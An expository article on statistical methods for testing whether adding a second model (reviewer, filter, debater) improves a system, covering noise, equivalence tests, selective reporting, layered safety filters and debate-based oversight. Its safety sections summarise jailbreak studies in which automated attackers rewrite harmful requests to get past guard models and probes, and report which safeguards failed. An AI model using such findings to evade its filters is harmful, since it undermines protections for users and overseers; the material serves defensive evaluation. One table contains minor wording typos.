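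Reusing the same drafts in every arm removes some of the noise. Tanveer did this, so accepted answers couldn't change. But the revisions were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and a second attempt might have done better even without the critique. To separate the effect of the critique from that of a second attempt, a tester could add an arm that asks for a new attempt at the same rejected answers without a critique.

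Another useful check is whether the test can detect a difference that is known to exist. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of check, comparing two samples from the same model and including changes with a known effect. If a test can't detect a reviewer that deliberately spoils one answer in ten, it probably can't detect a helpful reviewer.

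### Repeated runs

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of chance. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the particular questions in the test. Running each arm several times and averaging its scores on each question reduces prediction noise. (Voting is different, because it changes the system under test.)

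Averaging several answers per question can make much smaller differences between models detectable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with 198 questions, the same number as in GPQA Diamond. With one answer per question from each model, the smallest gap that the test can detect with 80 percent power is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it is 7.5 points. More answers can't shrink the gap to zero, because they don't remove data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that two typical models had to differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to be significant, but by only 2 to 4 points when the scores were averages over many answers.

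Some researchers run a test several times and report only how much the total score varies. That leaves out data noise, the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. In an example from Wang, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and each gives the same answers every time. Repeated runs would show no variation, but A could easily score higher than B on another 100 questions.

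Sampling ten answers to one question is no substitute for testing ten questions. If a tester counts those answers as separate observations, the error bars will be too narrow. The tester should count the average score on each question as one observation. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a substitute for averaging, unless people will use the system that way, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

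### Related questions

Questions can also depend on one another. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller calculated the standard error of a real model's score as 0.44 points when treating every question as independent, and 1.34 points, about three times as much, when allowing for the shared passages. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, allowing for the shared problems nearly doubled the standard error.

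The coin-toss calculation in McNemar's test assumes that questions are independent, so it can give a p-value that is much too low when several questions share a passage. One remedy is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws passages at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the questions about each one, and recalculates the difference between the arms. The spread of the results shows how much the difference would vary with other passages. A test in which each document contains several planted errors needs the same method, with whole documents drawn instead of passages.

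It's less clear when broad subjects should count as groups. When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions into their 14 subjects, the number of neighbouring pairs of models that the test couldn't separate rose from four to six. One pair had a gap of 6.6 points, which came mainly from a few subjects. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were treated as independent, but 13,621 with the grouping. The larger number is appropriate for a claim about subjects in general, but higher than necessary for a customer who cares about exactly those 14.

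### Many versions and one test

A developer who tries enough versions of a system will find one that looks better. If 20 useless changes each have an independent 5 percent chance of appearing significant, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. Tanveer compared three reviewers with no review, so the threshold would be about 0.017, and the result for gpt-oss-20b would still pass easily. With 40 comparisons the threshold is 0.00125, and Kotawala calculates that each comparison then needs about 2.1 times as many questions. In *evalci* (2026), Chandrahas corrected for all 36 comparisons among nine models on MMLU, and three of the eight gaps between models with adjacent ranks were not significant.

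Choosing the best of many versions exaggerates its score even if nobody calculates a p-value. Suppose ten versions of a debate are equally good and any two differ on 10 percent of 1,000 questions. The top scorer will beat the true average by about 1.1 points by luck. If voting has only three versions, its top scorer will gain about 0.6 points, so debate would appear half a point better than voting even though the two are equal. Part of debate's lead in Wunderlich and colleagues' test could have come from this. Testing the best versions on new questions would reveal the problem, but calculating a p-value for them wouldn't.

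Stopping a test as soon as the result becomes significant also makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance for noise to look like a real difference. The developer can avoid this by fixing the number of questions in advance or using a method designed for repeated checks. For MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that such a method needed about twice as many questions as a single test.

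### When the baseline makes too few errors

A baseline that scores 95 percent on 100 questions leaves a reviewer only five errors to fix. If the reviewer fixes all five and spoils no correct answers, p is 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Even a perfect reviewer needs at least six errors to fix before it can produce a significant result.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) describes an experiment on systems that check an answer by asking the model again, sometimes in different words, and replace the answer if too few of the responses agree with it. On 60 GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left only four errors that a replacement could fix, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a perfect checker from a useless one.

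The checkers that reworded the question never replaced an answer on those 60 problems, so the test could not measure whether their replacements help. Some systems still scored one problem higher than the baseline. Sethi traced this gain to a problem on which the model gave different answers to identical requests at temperature zero. A tester can avoid such an uninformative test by counting the baseline's errors beforehand, and can detect a checker that never intervenes by recording its interventions.

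Current models will make too few errors on many older benchmarks to show whether a second model helps. Harder or larger tests leave more errors to fix. A model with 95 percent accuracy would get about 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, enough to detect the benefit of a reviewer that fixes a fifth of those errors and changes very few correct answers to wrong ones.

### Showing that two arms are equally good

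A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a second model is useless. Altman and Bland (1995) warned medical researchers about this mistake in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. In Tanveer's self-review result, for example, the gain was 6 points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −1 to 13, so self-review might do nothing or might help a lot.

To claim that two arms are equally good, a tester first has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant, for example 2 points in either direction. The tester then usually runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new arm is more than 2 points worse and the other that it is more than 2 points better. Both tests succeed at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2.

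Testers have to fix the margin before the test, because otherwise they could choose one just wide enough to fit the result. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (one stored with less precise numbers to save memory) was about as good as the original. None of the claims had a numerical margin stated in advance.

Two models can also get nearly equal scores while differing on many answers. Singh compressed a Qwen model by two methods and tested both versions on 1,000 GSM8K problems, averaging over five runs. Their scores were only 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7 percent of the problems, one was right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that at that rate of disagreement, a test would need 2,730 problems to have 80 percent power to show equivalence within 2 points, but the formula allows for chance error in only one direction.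 If the true difference is zero, an error in either direction can push the confidence interval past the margin, so 2,730 problems would give about 60 percent power, and 80 percent would take about 3,780.

An equivalence margin can also be too wide to rule out a difference that matters. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) studied systems in which one model passes its internal memory of a question to another. It compared passing the memory of the right question with passing a mismatched one. On a set of medical questions, the interval for the difference was −1.34 to 2.14 points, which fell within the study's equivalence margin. But the whole system had gained only 0.3 points on those questions, so the memory's content could still have accounted for all of the gain. To rule out a 1-point benefit from a second model, a developer needs a margin below 1 point, and halving the margin takes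 four times as many questions.

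## Anecdotes, chosen examples and missing failures

Many claims about a second model are supported only by a story in which it caught an error. If the story is true, it shows that the second model can catch an error, but not how often it does, how many right answers it spoils, or whether the first model would have found the same error by checking again.

*The Star Chamber*, a Mozilla.ai blog post from February 2026, describes a tool that has GPT, Claude and Gemini review the same code and sorts their findings by how many of the models agree. The developer ran the tool on its own code and lists five problems it found, including a missing time limit and a risk of exposing secret keys in error messages. The post calls all five legitimate and "a good early signal that the approach works". But it doesn't count the problems the models missed or compare the results with those of a single model.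 All three models raised three of the five problems, so one model might have been enough to find those, though this is uncertain because the models had read summaries of one another's comments.

### What a log of catches leaves out

Suppose model B reviews 500 of model A's answers. The numbers in this log are invented.

| What happened | Answers |
|---|---|
| B reviewed the answer | 500 |
| B reported an error | 40 |
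| The error was real, and A fixed it | 25 |
| The error was real, and A would also have found it on a second pass | 18 |
| The answer was right, and the review spoiled it | 10 |

A company could advertise 40 catches, but 15 of them were false alarms, and 10 of those turned a right answer into a wrong one. The other 25 catches corrected wrong answers, so the net gain over no review is 15 answers, or 3 percentage points. Of those 25 corrections, 18 could have been made without the second model, so only 7 needed it.

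Even those seven catches don't prove that B is the better reviewer. The net gain from A's own second pass would be 18, plus any errors it finds that B missed, minus any right answers it spoils. B's net gain is 15, so if A finds no errors that B missed, B does better only if A spoils more than three right answers. To find out, the developer has to run A's second pass on all 500 answers. Running it only on B's 25 real catches would leave out both the right answers that A spoils and the errors that only A finds.

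The log also omits the errors that B missed. If 100 of the 500 answers were wrong, B found a quarter of the errors, but if only 30 were wrong, it found five sixths. Checking a random sample of the 460 answers that B approved would show roughly how many errors it missed.

Even a poor reviewer will catch some errors that make good anecdotes. If 100 of 500 answers were wrong, a program that flagged 40 answers at random would catch about eight errors. The number of anecdotes also grows with use. If a tenth of answers are wrong, a reviewer that finds only 1 percent of errors will catch about 100 errors in 100,000 answers.

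### Why two reviewers always find at least as much as one

Two reviewers who pool their findings keep everything either one found, so together they can't catch fewer errors than the better reviewer alone, and they catch more if the other reviewer finds even one new error. Song calls this gain mechanical. Two reviews by the same model usually produce it too, so a fair test compares the two models' pooled findings with the pooled findings from two passes by each model alone.

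Song's mixed pair of GPT-5.4 and Claude found 85 of the 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 found 64 and Claude found 56. If they had found errors independently, about 32 of Claude's 56 would have been errors GPT-5.4 missed, and the pair would have found about 96. The two models therefore overlapped more than independent reviewers would.

A smaller study in the same paper shows how pooling reviews can mislead. The models checked analyses of 12 news articles that contained 43 known errors. GPT-5.4 found 76.7 percent of the errors, and GPT-5.4 and Claude together found 86.0 percent, or four more. But the GPT-5.4 result pools three reviews of each article and the combined result pools six, so three more reviews by GPT-5.4 might have found those four errors too. Song therefore presents the result as descriptive, not as a matched comparison.

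Pooling can't reduce the number of false alarms either. In the news study, at most 15.5 percent of any reviewer's findings matched a known error, so a person checking them would have had to read at least six or seven for each match. In Song's check on published reviews from another benchmark, a mix of models caught more of GPT-4's faulty answers but fewer of Llama 2's. The false-alarm rate rose and fell with the number caught, as it would if the reviewers had only become more or less strict.

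A second model can also raise false alarms. The outside models in Song's main experiment produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of them to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer said that a feature or tool specific to the model that wrote the piece didn't exist. Song didn't validate the keyword search, so its counts are rough.

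### How selection creates success

The choice of example can reverse the impression a result gives. When Song had Claude and an outside model review some code for drawing charts, Claude reported 15 issues and the outside model reported six, with four in common. Only the outside model reported a way to crash the program. A vendor could mention just that crash, or just the 11 issues that only Claude reported. Nobody independently checked which issues were real.

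A fairer demonstration would use cases drawn at random. In the invented log, 20 random answers would include, on average, one real catch, 0.4 spoiled answers and more than 18 answers on which B reported nothing. This would be duller to watch, but it would give a buyer a much better idea of what to expect.

Researchers also choose which tasks to report. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* found that earlier papers had used few datasets, with little overlap between methods. Some tested their methods on mathematics, others on translation or programming, and some introduced a new dataset along with the new method. A method could therefore look good on its own tasks while its performance on the others remained unknown. The paper also criticizes researchers for often comparing new methods only with a single direct answer, which voting would have beaten too.

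Results on shared tasks are less favorable. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) tested several debate methods on the same datasets. The standard cooperative debate beat a single agent on most of them. Debates that required agents to oppose one another often did worse, and with a small Llama model they sometimes scored below the single agent.

The choice of settings can also change which method looks better. Smit and colleagues tried many settings for each method and published both the best and the median score. On 50 arithmetic questions with counterintuitive answers, the debate method of Du and colleagues scored 56 percent at its best and 46 percent at the median. Voting scored 56 and 52 percent. A paper could report a four-point gain for debate by comparing debate's best score with voting's median, even though debate is six points behind when the medians are compared.

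Smit and colleagues also tested whether good settings carry over to new tasks. They picked each method's settings on two datasets, then scored the method on a third dataset of the same general type. On medical questions, all but one of the multi-call methods beat a single agent. On the other datasets, only voting and one debate method did.

In the debate method Multi-Persona, a "devil" argues against another agent before a judge decides. It had been the worst method on a set of medical exam questions, but it became the best when the devil was prompted to agree 90 percent of the time. On counterintuitive arithmetic questions, more disagreement worked better. The 90 percent setting carried over to GPT-4 but not well to Mixtral. The researchers had picked that setting using 376 questions from the same medical dataset on which they reported the improved score, so part of the test wasn't new.

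Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and concluded that any debate system involves about a dozen design decisions that affect one another. Twelve decisions with only two options each would give a developer 4,096 possible systems to choose from. Most of the studies used a similar design by convention and did not systematically compare alternatives. Motger and colleagues warn that comparisons between studies are unreliable when papers don't state these decisions.

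Selective publication can exaggerate gains even if every paper is honest. Suppose adding a second model raises accuracy by 1 point, and many teams test this on 500 questions. If the addition changes whether the answer is correct on 10 percent of the questions, a gain has to be about 2.8 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant gains, every published figure will be at least 2.8 times the true one. Nobody knows how many failed tests of second models remain unpublished, but some disappointing results have been published, including those of several debate studies.

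### Fixing the method before the test

Before the final test on new questions, a developer should write down the system's settings, the setups to be compared, the scoring rule, the reasons for excluding a result and the planned statistical analysis. A dated public record is best because outsiders can check that nothing changed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*. Their system, EquiReview-R, reviews scientific papers. It starts with criticisms from an existing AI reviewer, E3, and checks each one against evidence in the paper, then keeps, narrows, merges or removes it. After that, it searches for problems the review missed. The researchers developed the system on 380 papers, then froze the method, the judging procedure and the statistics before testing it once on 271 unseen papers.

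EquiReview-R uses about three times as many calls as E3, so the researchers added an arm in which E3 kept generating criticisms until it had used about as many calls and tokens as EquiReview-R.

| | E3 | E3 with matched compute | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per paper | 8.0 | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Generated tokens per paper | 8,900 | 24,900 | 24,700 |
| Criticisms shown per paper | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
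| Papers with a major problem missed or unresolved | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Papers with an unjustified or overbroad major criticism | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |

With the extra compute, E3 produced four more criticisms per paper but missed only slightly fewer major problems. EquiReview-R nearly halved E3's share of papers with an unjustified major criticism (95 percent interval for the reduction: 3.1 to 11.6 percentage points). For missed problems, the researchers had planned only to show that EquiReview-R was not meaningfully worse than E3, and it passed that test.

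A further experiment shows why the number of problems caught is a poor measure on its own. The researchers tested the systems on versions of papers with an inserted problem and nearly identical versions without it. E3 with matched compute found 96.7 percent of the inserted problems and EquiReview-R found 95.8 percent, so a list of catches would have put E3 slightly ahead. But on the versions without the problem, E3 raised a false concern in 10.8 percent of cases, compared with 3.3 percent for EquiReview-R.

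The scoring is the experiment's weak point because all three judges were GPT-5.6 models, which may share errors, and the two main judges often disagreed about whether a problem was major. Zhang and colleagues say that experts and other model families need to validate the system before anyone deploys it. The experiment also tests a way of revising criticism, not the benefit of adding a different model.

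### Song's audit of earlier data

Researchers can also correct the record afterwards. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) originally reported that Claude reviewed work better in a fresh session than in the session that had produced it. Its average F1 score was 28.6 percent in the fresh session and 24.6 percent in the same session (p = 0.008). But that p-value came from the first of three runs, and the scores for each run look quite different.

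| Type of Claude review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Original session | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| Second pass in the original session | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |
| Sub-agent with the original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |

The fresh session came first only in the run that Song tested for significance, but the first version of the paper said the ranking was the same in all three runs.

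For the later experiment with outside models, Song audited all 900 session records. In the third run of original-session reviews, 92 percent of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output and excluded the run. It was the lowest-scoring run of its kind, so excluding it raised the average for original-session review to 27.1 percent and cut the fresh session's lead to 1.5 points. The p-value across all the runs rose from 0.021 to 0.26. By then, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) had already repeated the original result as established.

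Excluding data is less suspicious when it weakens the researcher's own claim, but Song also made choices in the audit that helped some models. Song removed 14 failed calls to outside models, which the software had scored as reviews that found nothing. This raised Gemini Flash's score in the condition without the original request from 24.6 to 27.0 percent. The higher figure covers only the reviews that worked, while a customer would also encounter the failures. Song published the results both ways. The remaining Claude records have no raw output to check them against, so Song calls them unverified.

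The corrected version of *Cross-Context Review* makes the narrower claim that a second review works better in a fresh session than in the original one. It also describes how separate Claude sessions reviewed the paper's first draft. One reported 15 errors, and a later one reported ten more in the references, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names. The false statement about the three runs was still published, and nothing in the 25 reported errors indicated that a mistake remained in the evidence for the paper's main claim.

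### Where anecdotes are useful

One case can disprove a claim that something never happens. If a vendor says a reviewer never spoils a right answer, a single spoiled answer refutes the claim. Likewise, a single error that only the reviewer catches proves that the first model doesn't find every error. A developer who learns that a program can expose secret keys should fix it without waiting to find out how often reviewers notice such faults.

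Anecdotes can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. Song's first reviewing session checked the numbers and the argument but didn't check whether the authors in the references were real. That suggests the hypothesis that reviewers often overlook invented references unless the prompt tells them to check. To test it, a researcher could plant false references in some papers, leave others clean, and compare a second model with another pass by the first. The case that inspired the hypothesis shouldn't count in the results, because the researcher already knows how it turned out.

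## Testing whether a second model makes a system safer

Very few requests to a chatbot are dangerous, so a safety filter can lower a system's average accuracy even when it works well. If 100 out of 100,000 requests would lead to a harmful answer, a system with no filter handles the other 99,900 correctly, for an accuracy of 99.9 percent. A filter that catches 95 of the harmful answers but also blocks 2 percent of the harmless ones makes about 2,000 mistakes. This lowers accuracy to 98 percent, so a developer who considered only average accuracy would remove the filter.

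Average accuracy gives a needless refusal the same weight as a working recipe for a poison. It is also a poor measure of how well a filter stops people who adapt their requests. If one wording in 1,000 gets past the filter, an attacker can keep trying until they find it, then reuse it and share it.

Safety tests count two kinds of error separately. A miss is a harmful output that the filter lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless output that it blocks. The miss rate is the number of misses as a share of all harmful outputs, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms as a share of all harmless ones.

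Reporting only a filter's false-alarm rate, or only the share of harmful answers it catches, can make a trade-off look like an improvement. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) trained a filter on 19,033 borderline answers labelled as safe to try to make it less cautious. The false-alarm rate fell by half, but the share of harmful answers caught fell by 17 percentage points. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filter models and found that they balanced false alarms against missed harmful content very differently, and that some blocked large amounts of safe content.

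### Two filters that share mistakes

The invented example now has a second filter. Each filter misses 5 percent of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, and the system blocks any output that either filter flags. The correlation between the filters' errors, φ, is 0.5 for both misses and false alarms.

By the joint-failure formula given earlier for two models, both filters miss 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 2.6 percent, of the harmful outputs. Both raise a false alarm on 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 1.02 percent, of the harmless ones, so at least one raises a false alarm on 2 + 2 − 1.02, or 2.98 percent, of them.

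| Arrangement | Harmful outputs caught (of 100) | Harmless outputs blocked (of 99,900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |
| One filter | 95 | 1,998 | 98.0% |
| Either of two objects, φ = 0.5 | 97.4 | 2,977 | 97.0% |
| Either of two objects, independent errors | 99.8 | 3,956 | 96.0% |
| Both of two object, φ = 0.5 | 92.6 | 1,019 | 99.0% |

The second filter catches two or three more harmful outputs and blocks 979 more harmless ones, or about 410 for each extra catch. That many false alarms could be acceptable if the harmful outputs are instructions for a weapon, and far too many if they are mild insults. If the system instead blocks an output only when both filters flag it, false alarms fall by half, but the system misses more harmful outputs than with one filter.

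If two filters' misses overlap, the second catches less of what the first missed, but if their false alarms overlap, it wrongly blocks fewer additional users. The two overlaps may differ, so a tester has to measure them separately. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched computer logs for signs of an intrusion and raised 37 distinct false alarms, only one of which came from more than one model. If filters' false alarms overlapped that little, their combined false-alarm rate would be close to the sum of their separate rates.

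The example also leaves out the most important alternative, making the first filter stricter. Most filters score each output and block those above a threshold. If the first filter catches 98 of the 100 harmful outputs when its threshold is lowered enough to block 3 percent of harmless ones, the second filter adds nothing. A fair test therefore gives every system the same false-alarm rate, as well as the same compute, before comparing how many harmful outputs each one misses.

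In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared filters for Anthropic's Claude models. They set each single filter and each pair to refuse 0.1 percent of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, then tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information. One filter was a small Claude model trained for the task. Another was a probe, a simple formula that uses the internal activity of the model it protects and needs almost no extra computation.

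A filter that averaged the scores of the probe and the small Claude model let through substantially fewer harmful answers than either did alone. Pairing the small Claude model with an even smaller language model, instead of a different kind of detector like the probe, helped only modestly. The two language models' scores were also more closely correlated than those of the probe and the small Claude model, which fits the idea that combining filters helps most when they make different mistakes. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test exchanges, which favours the pairs, but equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

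### Seven safeguards under attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured both kinds of error for a stack of seven safeguards around a small open model, Vicuna-7B. One was a guard model, a separate eight-billion-parameter language model that checks requests and answers. The others included probes, simple statistical filters and a prompt that reminds the model to refuse. In three separate runs, a program repeatedly rewrote 100 harmful requests to get past whichever defence it faced. The researchers also sent 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones.

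| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3.0% | 26% |
| Six safeguards without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven safeguards | 2.3% | 83% |

The guard model is a second model, and it made the system far safer. Adding the other six safeguards reduced successful attacks only from 9 to 7 out of 300, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the refusal rate on harmless requests more than tripled. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because few of their requests look as much like harmful ones as the test requests did.

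Testing the safeguards separately made the full stack look better than it was. The researchers predicted from the individual results that attacks on the stack of six safeguards would succeed 47 percent of the time, but 57 percent succeeded. The individual results also implied that the stack would refuse 60 of the 100 harmless requests, but it refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused when tested alone. Some safeguards change the model's instructions or the request, so later ones receive different input than they did when tested alone.

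The experiment also shows that results can depend heavily on the attacker. One probe blocked 89 percent of the harmful requests in their plain form but none of the rewritten ones. The guard model let through 3 percent of attacks by the first program but 19 percent of those by a second, which used a different method and only a thirtieth as many attempts. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member. Because none of the pairs included the guard model, this result is weak evidence about pairing two good filters.

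### What a test with no failures can support

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. It follows because a system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n trials without a failure, and that chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n.

If a developer assumed that the two filters in the example were independent, they would expect both to miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of harmful outputs. Showing that the rate is below 0.25 percent takes about 1,200 trials without a miss. With φ at 0.5, the filters would miss about 31 of the 1,200, so the test would quickly expose the false assumption. But even a pair that misses only 0.05 percent would fail the test about 45 percent of the time by letting through at least one harmful output.

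The trials have to be harmful requests. In the example, 1,200 ordinary requests would include about one harmful one, so a test with no misses would provide almost no evidence about the miss rate. Collecting 1,200 harmful requests from ordinary traffic would take 1.2 million requests. Testers usually write the harmful requests themselves, and the bound then applies only to requests like the ones they wrote. The trials also have to be independent. If the 1,200 requests are rewordings of 20 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 20 trials, and 20 trials without a miss support only a miss rate below about 14 percent.

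Wrong labels matter more when failures are this rare. *HaloGuard 2.0* examined 3,107 apparent errors by an early version of its filter and attributed 19.4 percent of them to mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. Another 18.1 percent involved disagreements about what the policy should forbid. If one answer in 100 has the wrong label, a test can't support a claim that a system fails on only one answer in 400, unless people check the apparent failures and a sample of the apparent successes.

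### Safety through debate

A system can also use a second model to try to make the answer safer instead of blocking it. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) had teams of three small open models respond to harmful requests, read one another's responses and revise their own, for three rounds. One version added GPT-4o-mini to question the debaters' assumptions. The table shows the share of unsafe responses on HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful help.

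| Method | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Each model revises alone | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Debate | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Each model revises alone using written safety rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |

Debate made responses safer than plain revision did, but on HarmBench, having a single model revise its response using written rules helped far more. The rules did worse on CoSafe, a set of conversations with less direct harmful requests. There, debates with a questioner produced 4.5 and 5.8 percent unsafe responses, while revision with written rules produced 8.1 and 11.2 percent, slightly more than single responses did. The debate figures include the first round, before any discussion, so the final answers were probably safer than these figures indicate.

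Unsafe responses were least common when the debaters had a memory. After a debate with an unsafe response, another model wrote down what had gone wrong, and the debaters received the relevant lessons on later requests. In one test with the first team, 36.8 percent of responses were unsafe in a single round with no memory. Three rounds of debate lowered the share to 28.9 percent, memory without discussion lowered it to 16.5 percent, and the two together lowered it to 11.7 percent. Most of the reduction therefore came from the written lessons, although those lessons came from earlier debates.

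Asad and colleagues ran two checks on whether debate did better only because it used more compute. In one, they let self-critique with written rules continue until it had generated about as many tokens as debate, and debate still had the lower error rate. But those debates seem to have used a memory of learned lessons, since without memory debate did worse on HarmBench than self-critique with the rules. A single model with both the extra revisions and the learned lessons would have been a better control.

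In the other check, each model wrote five separate responses, which took more tokens than a debate. On average, 42.7 percent of these responses were unsafe, compared with 28.9 percent in debates with a questioner. But writing more responses can't change the average unless something selects the safe ones. All five responses were unsafe for 29.7 percent of requests, so a filter that was good at picking a safe response could have nearly matched the debates. The study reports this figure as an optimistic bound and didn't test such a filter.

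A model called LlamaGuard classified the responses as safe or unsafe. It agreed with human labels on 87 percent of 315 responses, which is accurate enough to detect a large change unless its mistakes favour one method. In the memory versions, LlamaGuard's labels also determined which debates produced lessons, so the debaters may have learned to write responses that LlamaGuard labels safe, including some that are unsafe. Only human scores for each method could rule that out.

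Asad and colleagues tested whether models with memory still answered harmless questions, but didn't report the same test for debate without memory, so the results don't show how many useful answers debate alone would lose. The models with memory refused at most 1.8 percent of 1,000 trivia questions. Results varied more on harmless requests that look dangerous. Llama answered up to 9.2 percentage points more of them with memory than without it, but one combination of two kinds of memory lowered Mistral's rate by 14 points and Phi's by 8.

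In a further test on Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the full-size DeepSeek R1, each model gave far fewer unsafe responses in the third round than in the first. DeepSeek's share of unsafe responses fell from 28.3 to 2.5 percent. The reported results for these larger models don't include a comparison with revising alone, so they don't show that the other models' responses caused the improvement.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

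Debate, an older safety proposal, aims instead to help a person or a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. This judge is part of the system under test, unlike the judges that score finished answers in an evaluation. Debate is usually compared with a judge who decides alone and with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

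*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. The judges saw only the quotations and the arguments.

| Judge | Alone | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
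| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Adding an opponent clearly helped. The transcripts had the same word limit with and without one, so the judges didn't have more to read. More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. But much of the gain over judging without help must have come from learning what the story said, since a model that could read the story was right 92.5 percent of the time.

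*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat the judge working alone when the debaters had a document that the judge couldn't see, but it had little or no advantage when everyone had the same information. Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser often argues for the wrong answer.

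*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies conditions under which debate can help even when the judge sees everything. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with each solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic made the judge significantly more accurate than when only the solver argued. The share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same.

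In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat its claims unchecked. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure both conditions before building the system. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

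People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, though guessing between the two options would give 50 percent. It did not improve after they talked to a single adviser. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent in one test, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to about 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly improve the group's accuracy.

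All four studies measure whether a judge picks the right answer, not whether a finished product causes less harm. They also mostly have copies of one model argue against each other. They are evidence that an opposing argument can help a supervisor, but not that the opponent needs to be a different model.

### From a benchmark to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A benchmark score can be part of it, but the developer also has to show that the system will perform similarly outside the benchmark.

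This requires test cases unlike those used in development. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several of their filters to block 1 percent of one collection of ordinary instructions, and found that the filters blocked a different share of other harmless text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes stricter testing of a filter for Google's Gemini. The filter's designers tracked false alarms and misses separately for different kinds of conversation, and kept a set of long, randomly chosen conversations out of both training and tuning. A developer who adds a second filter also needs to choose the threshold and voting rule without using the test cases.

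Independent testers should also try to defeat the complete system, with time and skill comparable to those of the people it has to stop. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one serious failure. That is the lowest rate of any version in the study, but there were too few failures to rank the versions. The oldest version had 13 failures in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four failures on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time.

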